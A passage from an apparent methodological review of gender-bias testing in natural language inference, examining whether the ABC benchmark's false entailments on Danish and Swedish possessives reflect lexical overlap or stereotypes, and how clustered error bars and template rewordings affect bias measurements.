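The labels also need balancing, since two thirds of ABC's items are neutral and Liu and colleagues warn that a model may just learn the most common label. As in Rozen and colleagues' work, the test items should come from templates that the model has not trained on, and some should be longer than anything in ABC. Training with *hans* and testing with *hendes* would also be useful, because a model that had learned only a fact about the word *hans* would fail.

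### English "his" and other small words

Another explanation besides overlap also does not involve gender. After their English training, the XLM models may read *hans* as "his", which would make "entailment" a sensible answer. Training a model to represent translations similarly could even make this error more likely.

Comparing models trained with and without Danish data could help to test this explanation. González and colleagues mention an extension of XNLI's training set to Danish and Swedish but did not use it. The comparison might be less informative if the Danish pairs are translations from English, because few of their labels could then depend on the difference between *sin* and *hans*.

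Models may also give too little weight to small grammatical words in general. On HANS, practically all of 100 BERT runs treated "and" and "or" alike. "The lawyer danced, and the judge supported the doctors" entails that the lawyer danced, but a sentence of this kind with "or" in place of "and" entails neither half. Every run scored about 100% on the items with "and", and none scored above 3% on the items with "or".

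Yet models do respond to some small words. McCoy and Linzen's networks reacted to "no" and "not" even when the negation was irrelevant, and the BERT runs correctly rejected an average of 41% of hypotheses taken from clauses after words such as "if" and "unless". Models plausibly learn to use a small word when it predicts labels in the training data. "Not" predicts labels very well in MultiNLI, but the difference between *sin* and *hans* cannot predict them in English. If so, insensitivity to *hans* is more a result of the same training than a separate cause.

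*Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) suggests that large language models still have difficulty with small words. It tests models on focus particles, short words comparable to "only" or "even". The models' answers hardly changed when the researchers swapped the content words. But the models tended to do worse when the premise and hypothesis looked alike and the premise did not entail the hypothesis, as in ABC's anti-reflexive items.

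### Controls that would separate the causes

Small changes to an ABC item would make the explanations predict different answers. One is to name the second owner in the premise, so that the engineer takes *lægens briller* ("the doctor's glasses"). Every word in the hypothesis would still have a match in the premise, but nobody could read *lægens* as referring to the engineer. Another is to use a hypothesis about ownership that shares fewer words with the premise, such as *Brillerne tilhører ingeniøren* ("The glasses belong to the engineer").

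| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | If overlap decides | If the model reads *hans* as "his" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *hans briller* | The engineer's glasses are taken from the desk | Not entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
| *lægens briller* | The engineer's glasses are taken from the desk | Not entailment | Entailment | Not entailment |
| *hans briller* | The glasses belong to the engineer | Not entailment | Entailment less often | Entailment |
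| *hans briller* | The glasses belong to someone else | Entailment | Not entailment | Not entailment |

The second row is the most useful. If a model still answers "entailment" when the glasses are the doctor's, its errors after *hans* are weak evidence of a problem with pronouns, let alone gender. Running the same item in English would then show whether the problem is related to Danish.

Low-overlap hypotheses use words that do not appear in the premise, such as *tilhører* ("belong to"), so a model might answer "entailment" less often simply because the sentence is less familiar. Each one therefore needs a version with *sine*, for which "entailment" is correct. If the rate of "entailment" answers falls equally after *sine* and *hans*, the model has not become any better at distinguishing the two pronouns.

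The last row reverses the usual labels, because *hans* now makes the hypothesis true and *sine* makes it false. A model that always answers "entailment" would get the *hans* version right, so here too only the pair of answers is informative. Adding these hypotheses would also stop a model from succeeding by answering "entailment" whenever *sine* appears.

### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

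HANS remains difficult for small models trained in the traditional way. *UNMASK* (2026) fine-tuned BERT three times and reports average accuracies of 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap, subsequence and constituent items. The best method it lists for correcting BERT without harming its recognition of entailments raised these accuracies to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%. That method's results on the lexical-overlap items still varied widely between runs.

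Larger models do better on out-of-distribution (OOD) NLI data, meaning data unlike what they were trained on. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared three large commercial language models with RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two smaller successors to BERT. They trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa on all of SNLI, about 550,000 pairs, and the commercial models on only 10,000.

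| Model | SNLI | Average on six harder test sets |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.6% | 42.6% |
| DeBERTa-large | 93.1% | 48.4% |
| Command R, fine-tuned | 91.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned | 85.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, not fine-tuned | 82.4% | 76.9% |

In the last two rows, which are particularly relevant to ABC, fine-tuning raised the scores on SNLI but lowered them on the harder sets, by 11 points for Gemini. This would be expected if the models were learning SNLI's shortcuts, but Stacey and colleagues report only overall accuracy here, so we can't tell whether the new errors were false entailments. Anyone testing a current model on ABC should therefore first try it without NLI training.

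A model can benefit from patterns in MultiNLI without being fine-tuned on it. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) gave eight language models NLI items with all the nouns deleted. The models could not have memorised the 368 items newly written for the study. All eight kept more of their performance on new items written in MultiNLI's style than on items written to avoid its best-known clues. When the researchers instead deleted the small words that carry those clues, the advantage reversed. The experiment concerns clues such as negation rather than overlap.

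Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also found that damaged input pushes models towards a single answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MultiNLI items, up from 52% on intact ones. To test whether a model's scores still distinguished between items, they removed any constant preference by subtracting its average score for each label before choosing the highest. On this measure, DeepSeek kept 49% of its advantage over guessing, compared with 22% on its raw answers. The same correction would suit ABC, because a model might answer "entailment" to everything and still give that label a slightly higher score after *sine* than after *hans*.

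*VakyArth* (2026), a test of implied and figurative meaning in Indian languages, provides direct evidence of false entailments in large models. Four models together recognised 78.8% of the entailments, but they also answered "entailment" on 53.8% of the contradictions, more than twice as often as they answered "contradiction". The paper attributes these errors to the models taking figurative or indirect remarks literally. A high false-entailment rate therefore does not prove that a model relies on overlap, and ABC needs its controls for large models too.

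Overlap still seems to matter in some cases. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to do better on metaphor items when the premise and hypothesis are more alike, and suggests that this may explain their strong results. This is only a correlation, and longer sentences were also associated with lower scores. Sun and colleagues' items combine heavy overlap with other features. None of these studies varies overlap alone, in the way that the comparison between *hans briller* and *lægens briller* changes only the owner and keeps the hypothesis fixed.

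## Whether the errors show gender bias

A model that always answers "entailment", for instance because it relies on lexical overlap, makes the same errors on masculine and feminine items. A high false-entailment rate alone is therefore not evidence of gender bias. Evidence of bias requires a difference in error rates, either between *hans* and *hendes* or between jobs associated with men and jobs associated with women.

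### Small gaps in opposite directions

González and colleagues found only slight differences by gender. The Danish and Chinese models did better on masculine items, and the Russian and Swedish models did better on feminine ones.

If the models associated all occupations with men, they would link "his" to the subject more readily than "her" and so make more errors on masculine items. The Russian and Swedish results fit this prediction, but the Danish and Chinese results contradict it. The choice of network doesn't explain the pattern. XLM-100 was used for both Danish and Swedish, and XLM-15 for both Russian and Chinese, but each network made more errors on masculine items in one language and on feminine items in the other. Danish and Swedish have nearly the same rule and share a list of occupations, so a general gender bias in XLM-100 would probably have affected both in the same way.

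Gaps this small could have causes other than gender bias. One possessive may be more common than the other in the pretraining text, and a different fine-tuning run might reverse the gaps.

A small overall gap can also hide a large bias. Suppose a model wrongly answers "entailment" on 95% of engineer items with *hans* and 85% with *hendes*, and these rates are reversed for nurses. Averaged over the two jobs, the error rate is 90% for both pronouns, although the errors follow the stereotype for each job.

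Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-GAP*, call this "bias cancellation" and show that it can matter in practice. They took passages from English fiction that mention two men and two women and made four versions of each. One version swaps the names within each gender, so that Tom and Herbert change places. Two others turn the men into women and the women into men. The correct referent keeps its position in the passage throughout, so a model that relies on meaning should do equally well on all four. The researchers then calculated:

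Δ*I* = inconsistency across genders − inconsistency within genders

Inconsistency is the share of paired versions in which a model gets one right and the other wrong. Δ*I* subtracts the inconsistency that results merely from using a different name. BERT-large resolved 72.6% of the masculine pronouns and 72.1% of the feminine ones correctly, and the difference was not statistically significant. But its Δ*I* was significantly above zero, as it was for the other three models, so gender was affecting individual answers even though BERT-large's two averages nearly matched.

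### A general preference or a stereotype

A model may prefer one gender for every job, or it may prefer men for some jobs and women for others. Both preferences can be present at once, and results for each group of jobs help to separate them. Sharma and colleagues provide such results for NLI models that had to choose between "a male occupation" and "a female occupation". The table shows how often a model gave "male" the higher entailment probability:

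| Model and training data | Jobs held mostly by men | Jobs held mostly by women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 98% | 63% | 35 points |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 83% | 29% | 55 points |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 95% | 70% | 25 points |

A general preference for "male" would raise both percentages equally, so it cannot explain the differences in the last column. RoBERTa trained on SNLI gives the clearest evidence of a stereotype, because its predictions favored "male" for most premises about men's jobs and "female" for most about women's jobs. When RoBERTa was trained on MultiNLI, its predictions favored "male" in both groups, but much less consistently for women's jobs.

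The same breakdown would help with ABC. If *hans* is simply a more familiar word than *hendes*, the gap in errors between them should be about the same for engineers and nurses, but if a stereotype is involved, the gap should change with the job.

### The correlation with the share of women

González and colleagues tested whether the gender difference in a model's performance changed with the share of women in each occupation. They used national labour statistics where available, as well as US figures.

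| Language | Correlation with national statistics | Variance accounted for | Correlation with US statistics | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | −0.35 | 12% | −0.28 | 8% |
| Swedish | −0.36 | 13% | −0.34 | 12% |

The square of a correlation gives the proportion of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. For Danish, (−0.35)² = 0.1225, so the share of women in an occupation accounts for about 12% of the variation between occupations in the model's gender difference. That difference is small, and the 12% is a share of its variation rather than of the errors, so it does not mean that stereotypes caused 12% of the false entailments.

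The national figures correlate slightly more strongly than the US ones, by 0.02 in Swedish and 0.07 in Danish. We would expect this if a model had learned the stereotypes of the country whose language it was processing. But the national statistics also cover fewer occupations, so part of the difference may come from which jobs they leave out.

#### The sign

The correlations are negative, which is a problem for González and colleagues' argument that stereotypes cause the errors. If they did, the number of extra errors on feminine items should rise with the share of women in the occupation, and the correlations should be positive.

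Whether −0.35 supports this explanation depends on how one calculates the difference:

| Difference between feminine and masculine items | What the stereotype predicts | What −0.35 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on feminine items minus error rate on masculine items | Positive correlation | Evidence against the explanation |
| Accuracy on feminine items minus accuracy on masculine items | Negative correlation | Evidence for the explanation |

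González and colleagues call the quantity a "relative error increase" in one section and "performance differences" in the next, and they give no formula. If it is a relative error increase, the result contradicts their explanation, because the models would have made relatively fewer errors with "her" in jobs with more women. If they subtracted accuracies instead, the negative sign fits their explanation. They may well have subtracted accuracies, since they present the correlations as a sign of bias, but the paper's wording is unclear. Recalculating the difference from the models' answers would show which measure they used.

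Other studies avoid the problem by defining the quantity explicitly. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) had models fill the gap in Winogender sentences such as "The nurse notified the patient that _ shift would be ending in an hour." It then correlated the probability of a feminine pronoun with the share of women in the occupation. A positive correlation can only mean that the model's choices follow the labour statistics, and zero means that the two have no linear relationship.

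#### The significance

The national statistics cover only some of ABC's 60 occupations. If each occupation counts as one data point, the fewer they cover, the larger a correlation must be to reach *p* < 0.01. A correlation that large would appear in fewer than one sample in a hundred if there were no relationship.

| Language | Occupations with national statistics | Correlation needed for *p* < 0.01 |
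|---|---|---|
| Danish | 51 | 0.36 |
| Swedish | 50 | 0.36 |
| Russian | 38 | 0.41 |
| Chinese | 10 | 0.77 |

The Danish correlation of −0.35 falls just short of this level, and the Swedish one of −0.36 is so close that whether it passes depends on rounding. Both pass the looser and more common threshold of *p* < 0.05, which requires about 0.28. The Danish estimate is still imprecise, since with 51 occupations its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to −0.08. The Chinese data cover ten occupations, too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship.

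ABC has 76 sentences for each of 51 occupations, which gives 3,876 comparisons between *hans* and *hendes*. If each sentence counts as a data point, a correlation of just 0.04 would reach *p* < 0.01. That would greatly overstate the evidence, because all 76 sentences about nurses are paired with the same figure for the share of women, and they use the same templates as the sentences about engineers. González and colleagues do not specify whether their data points were sentences or occupations. Averaging by occupation would be the natural choice, and the significance of the Danish result is then borderline.

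These averages also rest on few correct answers. If the Danish model made no errors on reflexive items, it answered about 638 anti-reflexive items correctly, an average of fewer than 11 of the 152 for each occupation. On the same assumption, the Swedish model averaged between six and seven. An unusual verb in one template could therefore noticeably change the gap for a particular occupation.

The correlations are worth following up, but they are weak evidence that stereotypes influenced these models. They also cannot explain why the models predicted "entailment" nearly every time.

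### Why equal answers prove little

Finding no difference between *hans* and *hendes* would not show that a model is fair, either. On the NLI version of Winogender, a model that always gives the same answer has perfect gender parity. So does a version of InferSent that Poliak and colleagues trained on the hypotheses alone. Because the pronoun is in the premise, this model cannot distinguish "his" from "her" and must answer both versions of an item identically. After training on MultiNLI, it got 50.43% of the items right, almost exactly as many as the full model.

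In SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues tested a model that represents a text by averaging its word vectors. Its input included the pronoun, but the model scored 100% for parity and 50% for accuracy.

On ABC, a low overall score almost guarantees high parity. A model's results differ between *hans* and *hendes* only when it gets one right and the other wrong, so each difference requires a correct anti-reflexive answer. If the Danish model gave 638 such answers, its results differed in at most 638 of 4,560 sentences, or 14%. Its parity was therefore at least 86%, regardless of what it had learned about gender. By the same calculation, the Swedish model's parity was at least 91%.

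Constant answers can make a model look fair, and they can also hide a stereotype. A stereotype can add a false entailment only where the model would otherwise have answered correctly, so if the model already answers "entailment" on 93% of the items for other reasons, a stereotype can add errors only on the remaining 7%. Comparing probabilities would reveal more. A model that gives "entailment" a probability of 0.97 after *hans* and 0.80 after *hendes* answers both items identically, but its confidence depends on the pronoun. The probability of "neutral" should stay in the calculation, because removing it can make a tiny preference look large.

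### Separating bias from brittleness

Brittleness is a model's tendency to make mistakes because of small details in the wording, whichever social group the sentence mentions. Anantaprayoon and colleagues separate it from bias by counting an error as biased only if the wrong label matches a stereotype. They suggest that Chinese NLI models make so many other errors because the models may not learn enough about gender from existing training data. Their method does not work for ABC, where "entailment" is the only possible error and both stereotypes and word matching lead to it.

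*Keeping Up with the Language Models* (Baldini, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) compares pairs of answers. It starts from BBNLI, an English test of about 2,300 items on gender, race and religion. The test's premises come from real sources, and its hypotheses are sweeping generalisations that repeat or reverse a stereotype. No premise supports or rules out such a generalisation, so the correct label is always "neutral".

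Four models fine-tuned for NLI got about 95% of BBNLI right on average, which left few errors to study. Baldini and colleagues therefore built a harder version, BBNLI-next. They masked words in the hypotheses, used BERT to fill the gaps, and kept sentences that at least one of three NLI models got wrong. They then checked the sentences by hand and made sure each had a counterpart about the other group. BBNLI-next has 12,860 items, and the four models' average accuracy fell to 57.5% on it.

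They then sorted the errors by comparing the answers within each pair. For a hypothesis that women are less talented than men at software engineering, and its counterpart with the two groups exchanged, the main patterns are:

| Women less talented | Men less talented | How the errors count |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral or contradiction | Bias that follows the stereotype |
| Neutral or contradiction | Entailment | Bias that goes against the stereotype |
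| Entailment | Entailment | Brittleness |
| Contradiction | Contradiction | Brittleness |

If one answer is "neutral" and the other "contradiction", the error counts as following the stereotype when the model rejects the claim about men and as going against it when the model rejects the claim about women. The three categories add up to the total error rate. For the 5,168 gender items in BBNLI-next, the results were:

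| Model | All errors | Follow the stereotype | Go against it | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 26.9% | 10.2% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| ELECTRA | 55.3% | 17.3% | 11.6% | 26.4% |
| RoBERTa | 33.7% | 11.5% | 13.0% | 9.2% |
| BART | 33.9% | 8.4% | 11.3% | 14.2% |

Between 27% and 48% of each model's errors on gender were thus the same for both groups. ELECTRA's results on religion are an even clearer example of the pattern that must be ruled out when using ABC to measure bias. It got 76.3% of those items wrong, but it gave both members of every pair the same label, so none of these errors depended on the religious group. Counting them as bias would make the model appear extremely prejudiced.

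The researchers deliberately kept difficult items, so the error rates do not estimate how often the models go wrong on BBNLI-like text. They selected these items using three of the four models, leaving out ALBERT.

Baldini and colleagues count errors that differ between the groups as bias, in either direction. They fairly criticise BBNLI's original score for subtracting one direction from the other, which brings back the cancellation problem: a model with strong biases both ways would appear unbiased. But a model that sometimes changes its answer at random when one word changes would also produce errors in both directions, in roughly equal numbers. RoBERTa's 11.5% and 13.0% could therefore reflect opposing biases on different topics, random instability, or both. A baseline like the name swaps in Counter-GAP would help to distinguish bias from instability.

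#### When changed answers follow a stereotype

Random instability should not favour the stereotype, so an imbalance between errors that follow it and errors that go against it is better evidence of gender bias than the total number of changed answers. *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* makes this comparison on the NLI version of Winogender. It calls an item a "gotcha" if the correct reading goes against the occupation's stereotype, as when "she" refers to the engineer. In that example, an error follows the stereotype if a model gets the "she" version wrong and the matching "he" version right.

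| Model | Errors that depend on the pronoun's gender | Follow the stereotype | Go against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 16% | 9% | 7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 22% | 21% | 1% |
| DeBERTa-base | 20% | 17% | 3% |
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 41% | 41% | 0% |

All the figures are shares of a model's total errors. The larger models made fewer errors overall, so a higher percentage is based on fewer cases and does not necessarily mean more stereotyped mistakes. T5-base's errors are nearly balanced, so instability could explain most of them, but it cannot plausibly explain DeBERTa-xlarge's. Even for DeBERTa-xlarge, 59% of the errors did not depend on the pronoun's gender.

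ABC's items would allow the same count. An error follows the stereotype if the model wrongly answers "entailment" only after *hans* for a job held mostly by men, or only after *hendes* for a job held mostly by women. With equal numbers of both kinds of job, a general preference for one possessive would add about as many errors that follow the stereotype as errors that go against it. An excess of errors that follow the stereotype would then be hard to attribute to word frequency or lexical overlap. The sign of the difference would also be easy to interpret, unlike the sign of the correlation.

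Tests of newer models still find effects of gender, though their size varies widely. Baldini and colleagues asked Llama 3 and other generative models whether the premises in BBNLI-next supported the hypotheses, and between 3% and 7.4% of the answers were biased. With one prompt, the smaller Llama 3 model gave biased answers 5.6% of the time overall but 17.9% of the time on the stereotype that men are better programmers. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) reports gender-bias scores for three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on WinoBias, an English coreference test with sentences that match or contradict occupational stereotypes. The scores fell from 20.0 for the smallest model to 6.7 for the largest. Neither result can be used to predict how these models would handle *hans* and *hendes*.

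### Translation and coreference as a check

ABC's other tasks offer a partial check because they do not involve comparing a premise with a hypothesis. If a coreference system links *hans* to the accountant, overlap between two sentences cannot be the cause. GenDa Lens can already split such errors by occupational stereotype, and the NLI results need the same breakdown.

González and colleagues report evidence of gender bias in every combination of task and language they tested. The translation results are less direct evidence about errors, because English "his" and "her" are ambiguous, so a translation of "The mechanic needs his tools to work" can be correct with either a reflexive or an anti-reflexive possessive. If a system chooses the reflexive more often for "his" than for "her", gender has influenced its reading, but the system has not broken a rule of grammar. The translation and coreference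 systems also differed from the XLM models that labelled the NLI items. The results from those systems make it more plausible that language systems treat masculine and feminine possessives differently, but they cannot show that gender bias caused the XLM models' false entailments.

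## Whether scores survive changes in wording

González and colleagues generated the 13,680 items in each language from only 38 templates, so an error bar that treats the items as independent is too narrow. Even a correct error bar covers only templates like the ones in the set. To find out whether a result depends on the wording, researchers have to rephrase the sentences. When they have rephrased other templates, the measured bias has often shrunk, grown or changed direction.

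### Clustered items and error bars

Suppose a test has four templates, each filled with ten occupations. A model gets every item from one template right and every item from the other three wrong, so it scores 10 out of 40, or 25%. The standard error measures how far a score would typically move with a new set of items. The usual formula gives √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 40), or 6.8 percentage points. But changing the occupation never affected whether this model was right, so the test provides only four independent observations, one per template. With 4 in place of 40, the standard error is 21.7 points.

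In practice, results within a template are similar without being identical. For such cases, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error. When each item scores 1 or 0, it is approximately:

clustered standard error = √(sum of *D*² over all templates) ÷ number of items

Here *D* is the number of right answers in a template minus the number expected from the overall average. In the example, the expected number is 2.5 per template, so *D* is 7.5 for one template and −2.5 for the other three. The formula gives √75 ÷ 40, again 21.7 points. If errors were unrelated within templates, this formula would give about the same answer as the usual one.

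Miller calculated both standard errors for three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats each mathematics problem in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

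A formula from survey statistics, which *GYROval* (2026) cites in discussing tests of language models, makes it possible to estimate the effect on ABC. The "design effect" is the factor by which clustering reduces the effective number of items:

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of items per group, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different groups) to 1 (identical). Working backwards from Miller's figures gives a *ρ* of very roughly 0.1 for RACE-H, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.5 for DROP.

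Each ABC template produces 240 anti-reflexive items. The table shows the formula applied to a false-entailment rate of 93%, which is the Danish model's rate if it labelled every reflexive item correctly.

| *ρ* | Effective number of items | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,120 | ±0.5 points |
| 0.1 | 366 | ±2.6 points |
| 0.3 | 125 | ±4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 76 | ±5.7 points |
| 1 | 38 | ±8.1 points |

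González and colleagues report neither error bars nor results by template, so the true *ρ* is unknown. But even with the widest margin of error, the model still answers "entailment" after *hans* and *hendes* most of the time.

The gap between *hans* and *hendes* needs its own standard error, because the two versions of a sentence differ only in the pronoun. Miller advises anyone comparing two models on the same questions to subtract the scores question by question before computing a standard error, and the same method suits a comparison of two pronouns. For ABC, one would average the difference within each template and compute the standard error from the 38 averages. Errors that an awkward verb causes after both pronouns would then cancel out.

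ABC's items also cluster by occupation, since an occupation such as "engineer" appears in every template. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) handles a similar problem with a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effect of gender while allowing each template and each trait word its own average score. An analysis of ABC could use occupations in place of trait words. However, that model treats the effect of gender as the same in every template. If the effect varies, the regression has to allow for that too, or its error bars will again be too narrow.

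The clustered formula is also less reliable when there are few templates. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the standard minimum and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test produces false positives 8% to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. ABC has 38 templates, somewhat fewer than the minimum. For small test sets, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model with explicit groups.

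### Three rewordings of BiasNLI

All these calculations treat the templates as a random sample of possible templates, but people choose them, often without explaining why. BiasNLI is an extreme case, because all its items come from a single frame ("The accountant ate a bagel", "The man ate a bagel"). Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, wrote three new versions of it:

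- The passive voice, as in "A bagel was eaten by an accountant".
- The present tense.
- "The" in place of "a" or "an" for both the person and the object.

Each change appeared in both the premise and the hypothesis, so "neutral" remained the correct label. A small group of language-processing experts reviewed the rewordings.

BiasNLI's own scores do not compare men with women, so Seshadri and colleagues added two measures that do. The first is the average probability that the model gave to "neutral" when the hypothesis had a female word, minus the average when it had a male word. The second is the same difference in the share of items that the model labelled "neutral". On both, zero means equal treatment, and a negative value means that the model was further from the correct answer when the hypothesis mentioned a woman. The model was RoBERTa, fine-tuned on 80,000 SNLI pairs.

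| Female minus male | Original template | Rewordings, combined | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "neutral" | −0.037 | 0.007 | 0.058 |
| Share of "neutral" answers | −0.114 | 0.028 | 0.171 |

The gap in probability between men and women shrank by 81% and changed sign. The combined figure is only 0.007, but the standard deviation is eight times as large, so the small figure is not evidence that the model treats men and women alike. The model answered "neutral" 11.4 points less often for women on the original template, but 17.5 points more often for women on the passive version. If the three rewordings count equally, the probability gaps on the other two must average about −0.046, so the combined figure is small because it includes gaps in opposite directions.

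The rewordings are not perfectly equivalent. "The man ate the bagel" suggests more strongly than "A man ate a bagel" that the man is the accountant, so a model could reasonably answer "neutral" less often. But that should affect "man" and "woman" about equally, so it does not explain a reversal between them. A more serious limitation is that the experiment covers one model and three rewordings, and a second fine-tuning run might have produced a different pattern.

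Seshadri and colleagues also reworded templates for sentiment analysis, where a model judges whether a text is positive or negative, and the results were steadier. Of 40 rewordings, 27 led to the same conclusion about gender bias as the original template. Twelve changed whether the difference was significant, and one reversed the direction of a significant difference.

These findings are relevant to ABC because its general frame pairs an active premise with a passive hypothesis. The scores cannot show whether an active hypothesis would produce the same gap between *hans* and *hendes*. But ABC's templates are more varied than BiasNLI's single frame, so results for each template would already be quite informative.

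### Rebuilding Winogender and BiasNLI

In the same year, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, tested more models on more kinds of change. For Winogender, they added a clause such as "who just returned from the beach", added an adjective, or replaced words with near-synonyms. They then counted the pairs of sentences in which a model linked "he" to one person and "she" to the other. The table shows this mismatch for five systems that resolve pronouns, three of them versions of the question-answering model UnifiedQA:

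| Version of Winogender | SpanBERT | UnifiedQA small | UnifiedQA base | UnifiedQA large | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 5.8% | 16.7% | 15.4% | 9.2% |
| Clause after the occupation | 4.5% | 5.5% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 10.1% |
| Clause after the other person | 10.3% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 15.8% | 8.8% |
| Adjective after the occupation | 4.9% | 5.4% | 15.6% | 25.5% | 9.8% |
| Synonyms | 7.9% | 7.5% | 17.9% | 15.8% | 12.1% |

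Rewording the sentences changes the ranking in several places. UnifiedQA large has slightly less mismatch than UnifiedQA base on the original sentences, but ten points more when an adjective follows the occupation. SpanBERT and UnifiedQA small tie on the original sentences, and which one has less mismatch varies across the reworded versions. But the two larger UnifiedQA models have the most mismatch in every version, including those not in the table, so the broad division between more and less consistent systems remains.

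Some of the smaller changes may be noise. Winogender has 240 pairs of "he" and "she" sentences, so SpanBERT's rise from 5.8% to 7.9% with synonyms is a rise from 14 pairs to 19. The rise for UnifiedQA large is too big to dismiss as noise, but its cause is uncertain because the added adjectives include "beautiful", "gentle", "aggressive" and "strong", which have gender associations of their own. A model that resolves "she" differently after "the engineer, who was beautiful" may be showing gender bias that the original sentence did not elicit. The added clauses are a cleaner test, since returning from the beach has no obvious connection with gender, and they raised the same model's mismatch by eight points.

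For BiasNLI, the researchers added a clause to both sentences or made both verbs negative, as in "The doctor did not buy a bagel". The score is the percentage of items labelled "neutral", so a higher figure counts as *less* bias:

| Model | Original | Added clause | Negative verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 51.3% | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| ALBERT | 44.8% | 60.9% | 45.8% |
| ELMo with Decomposable Attention | 41.6% | 40.4% | 13.4% |
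| RoBERTa-large, trained on WANLI | 16.8% | 15.7% | 10.5% |
| RoBERTa-base, trained on SNLI | 15.3% | 30.3% | 20.0% |

Negation also changed the ranking, moving the ELMo model from third place to fourth, below RoBERTa-base, which had been last. DistilRoBERTa and ALBERT stayed in the top two places throughout. By Selvam and colleagues' own definition, the ELMo model's fall from 41.6% to 13.4% is an increase in bias, although they describe it as a reduction.

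The fall probably has little to do with gender. A model that associates negation with contradiction will answer "neutral" less often for men and women alike, which counts as bias under this score. Selvam and colleagues' NLI results therefore show that this kind of score can change for reasons unrelated to gender. Seshadri and colleagues' results show that the gap between men and women can also change.

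Selvam and colleagues also varied the list of occupations while keeping the wording fixed. They drew 10% of BiasNLI's 164 occupations at random, rebuilt the dataset from those 16 or so, tested every model on it, and repeated this 100 times. The scores of ALBERT, DistilRoBERTa and the ELMo model overlapped considerably. Their order may depend on the choice of occupations, but the overlap doesn't establish this, because all the models saw the same occupations in each draw. If a difficult set lowered every score together, the ranges would overlap even though the order never changed. Subtracting one model's score from another's within each draw would show whether their order changes.

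The spread narrowed when the researchers sampled 25% or 50% of the occupations. That is reassuring for ABC's list of 60 occupations, but less so for its analysis of Chinese labour statistics, which uses only ten.

### Corrections to Winogender

The changes so far leave an existing test's design intact. *WinoPron* instead revised Winogender because its creators, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, found faults in the original:

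- Of the 120 templates, 89 have a subject pronoun ("he"), 27 a possessive ("his") and only 4 an object pronoun ("him"), yet the usual scores treat all three forms as equivalent.
- Some pairs of templates differ before the pronoun as well as after it. In one, the counselor speaks to the patient in the first sentence and the patient speaks to the counselor in the second. A system that always chose the first person mentioned would get both right.
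- Grammar rules out "they" in 17% of the templates without further changes, because "he was" has to become "they were".
- There are typographical errors.

The NLI version of Winogender uses the original sentences as premises, so faults in those sentences can affect its results too.

WinoPron has 120 templates for each of the three forms. Filling the templates with "he", "she", "they" and the newer pronoun "xe" gives 1,440 sentences. An annotator who had not written them judged that 98.2% had a single, correct referent.

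All nine coreference systems and language models tested did worse on the new set. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of correct links a system finds with the share of its links that are correct, fell by about ten points on average. FLAN-T5-xl fell from 97.4 to 89.0, and LingMess, a specialised coreference system, from 85.5 to 64.4. The corrections explain only part of the drop, because the new set also contains "xe", on which LingMess scored close to zero, and many more object pronouns, on which every model did worse. The ranking shifted a little, with LingMess falling from fourth to sixth, but the largest FLAN-T5 models stayed at the top.

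The results on bias were less stable. The researchers counted a pronoun as biased for an occupation only if a model could resolve the same pair of templates with some other pronoun, which excludes sentences that the model cannot resolve with any pronoun. They then listed the affected occupations for each pronoun form. For SpanBERT-large, the lists for "she" and object "her" had no occupations in common, and the lists for "she" and possessive "her" shared only 29% of their combined occupations. SpanBERT-base favoured linking "them" to the manager but avoided the same link for "their".

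The researchers conclude that each grammatical form has its own biases. But WinoPron has just one pair of templates for each occupation and form, so changing the form also changes the rest of the sentence. The lists might differ as much between two sets of sentences that both used "she". ABC has an advantage here because it uses only possessives and puts every occupation in all 38 templates.

### Prompts and context in large language models

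Two newer studies show similar instability in large language models. They measure which pronoun a model produces for a person of unknown gender, and neither tests NLI.

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, examined whether a prompt that looks like a test of gender bias changes the result. They gave six open models short descriptions, such as "There is a person with long hair", and measured the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" as the next reference to that person. Some versions added an instruction to complete the description, and some also mentioned gender, for example by asking the model to infer it. These changes moved about half of the probability from one pronoun to another in most of the models, consistently making "they" more likely and "he" less likely.

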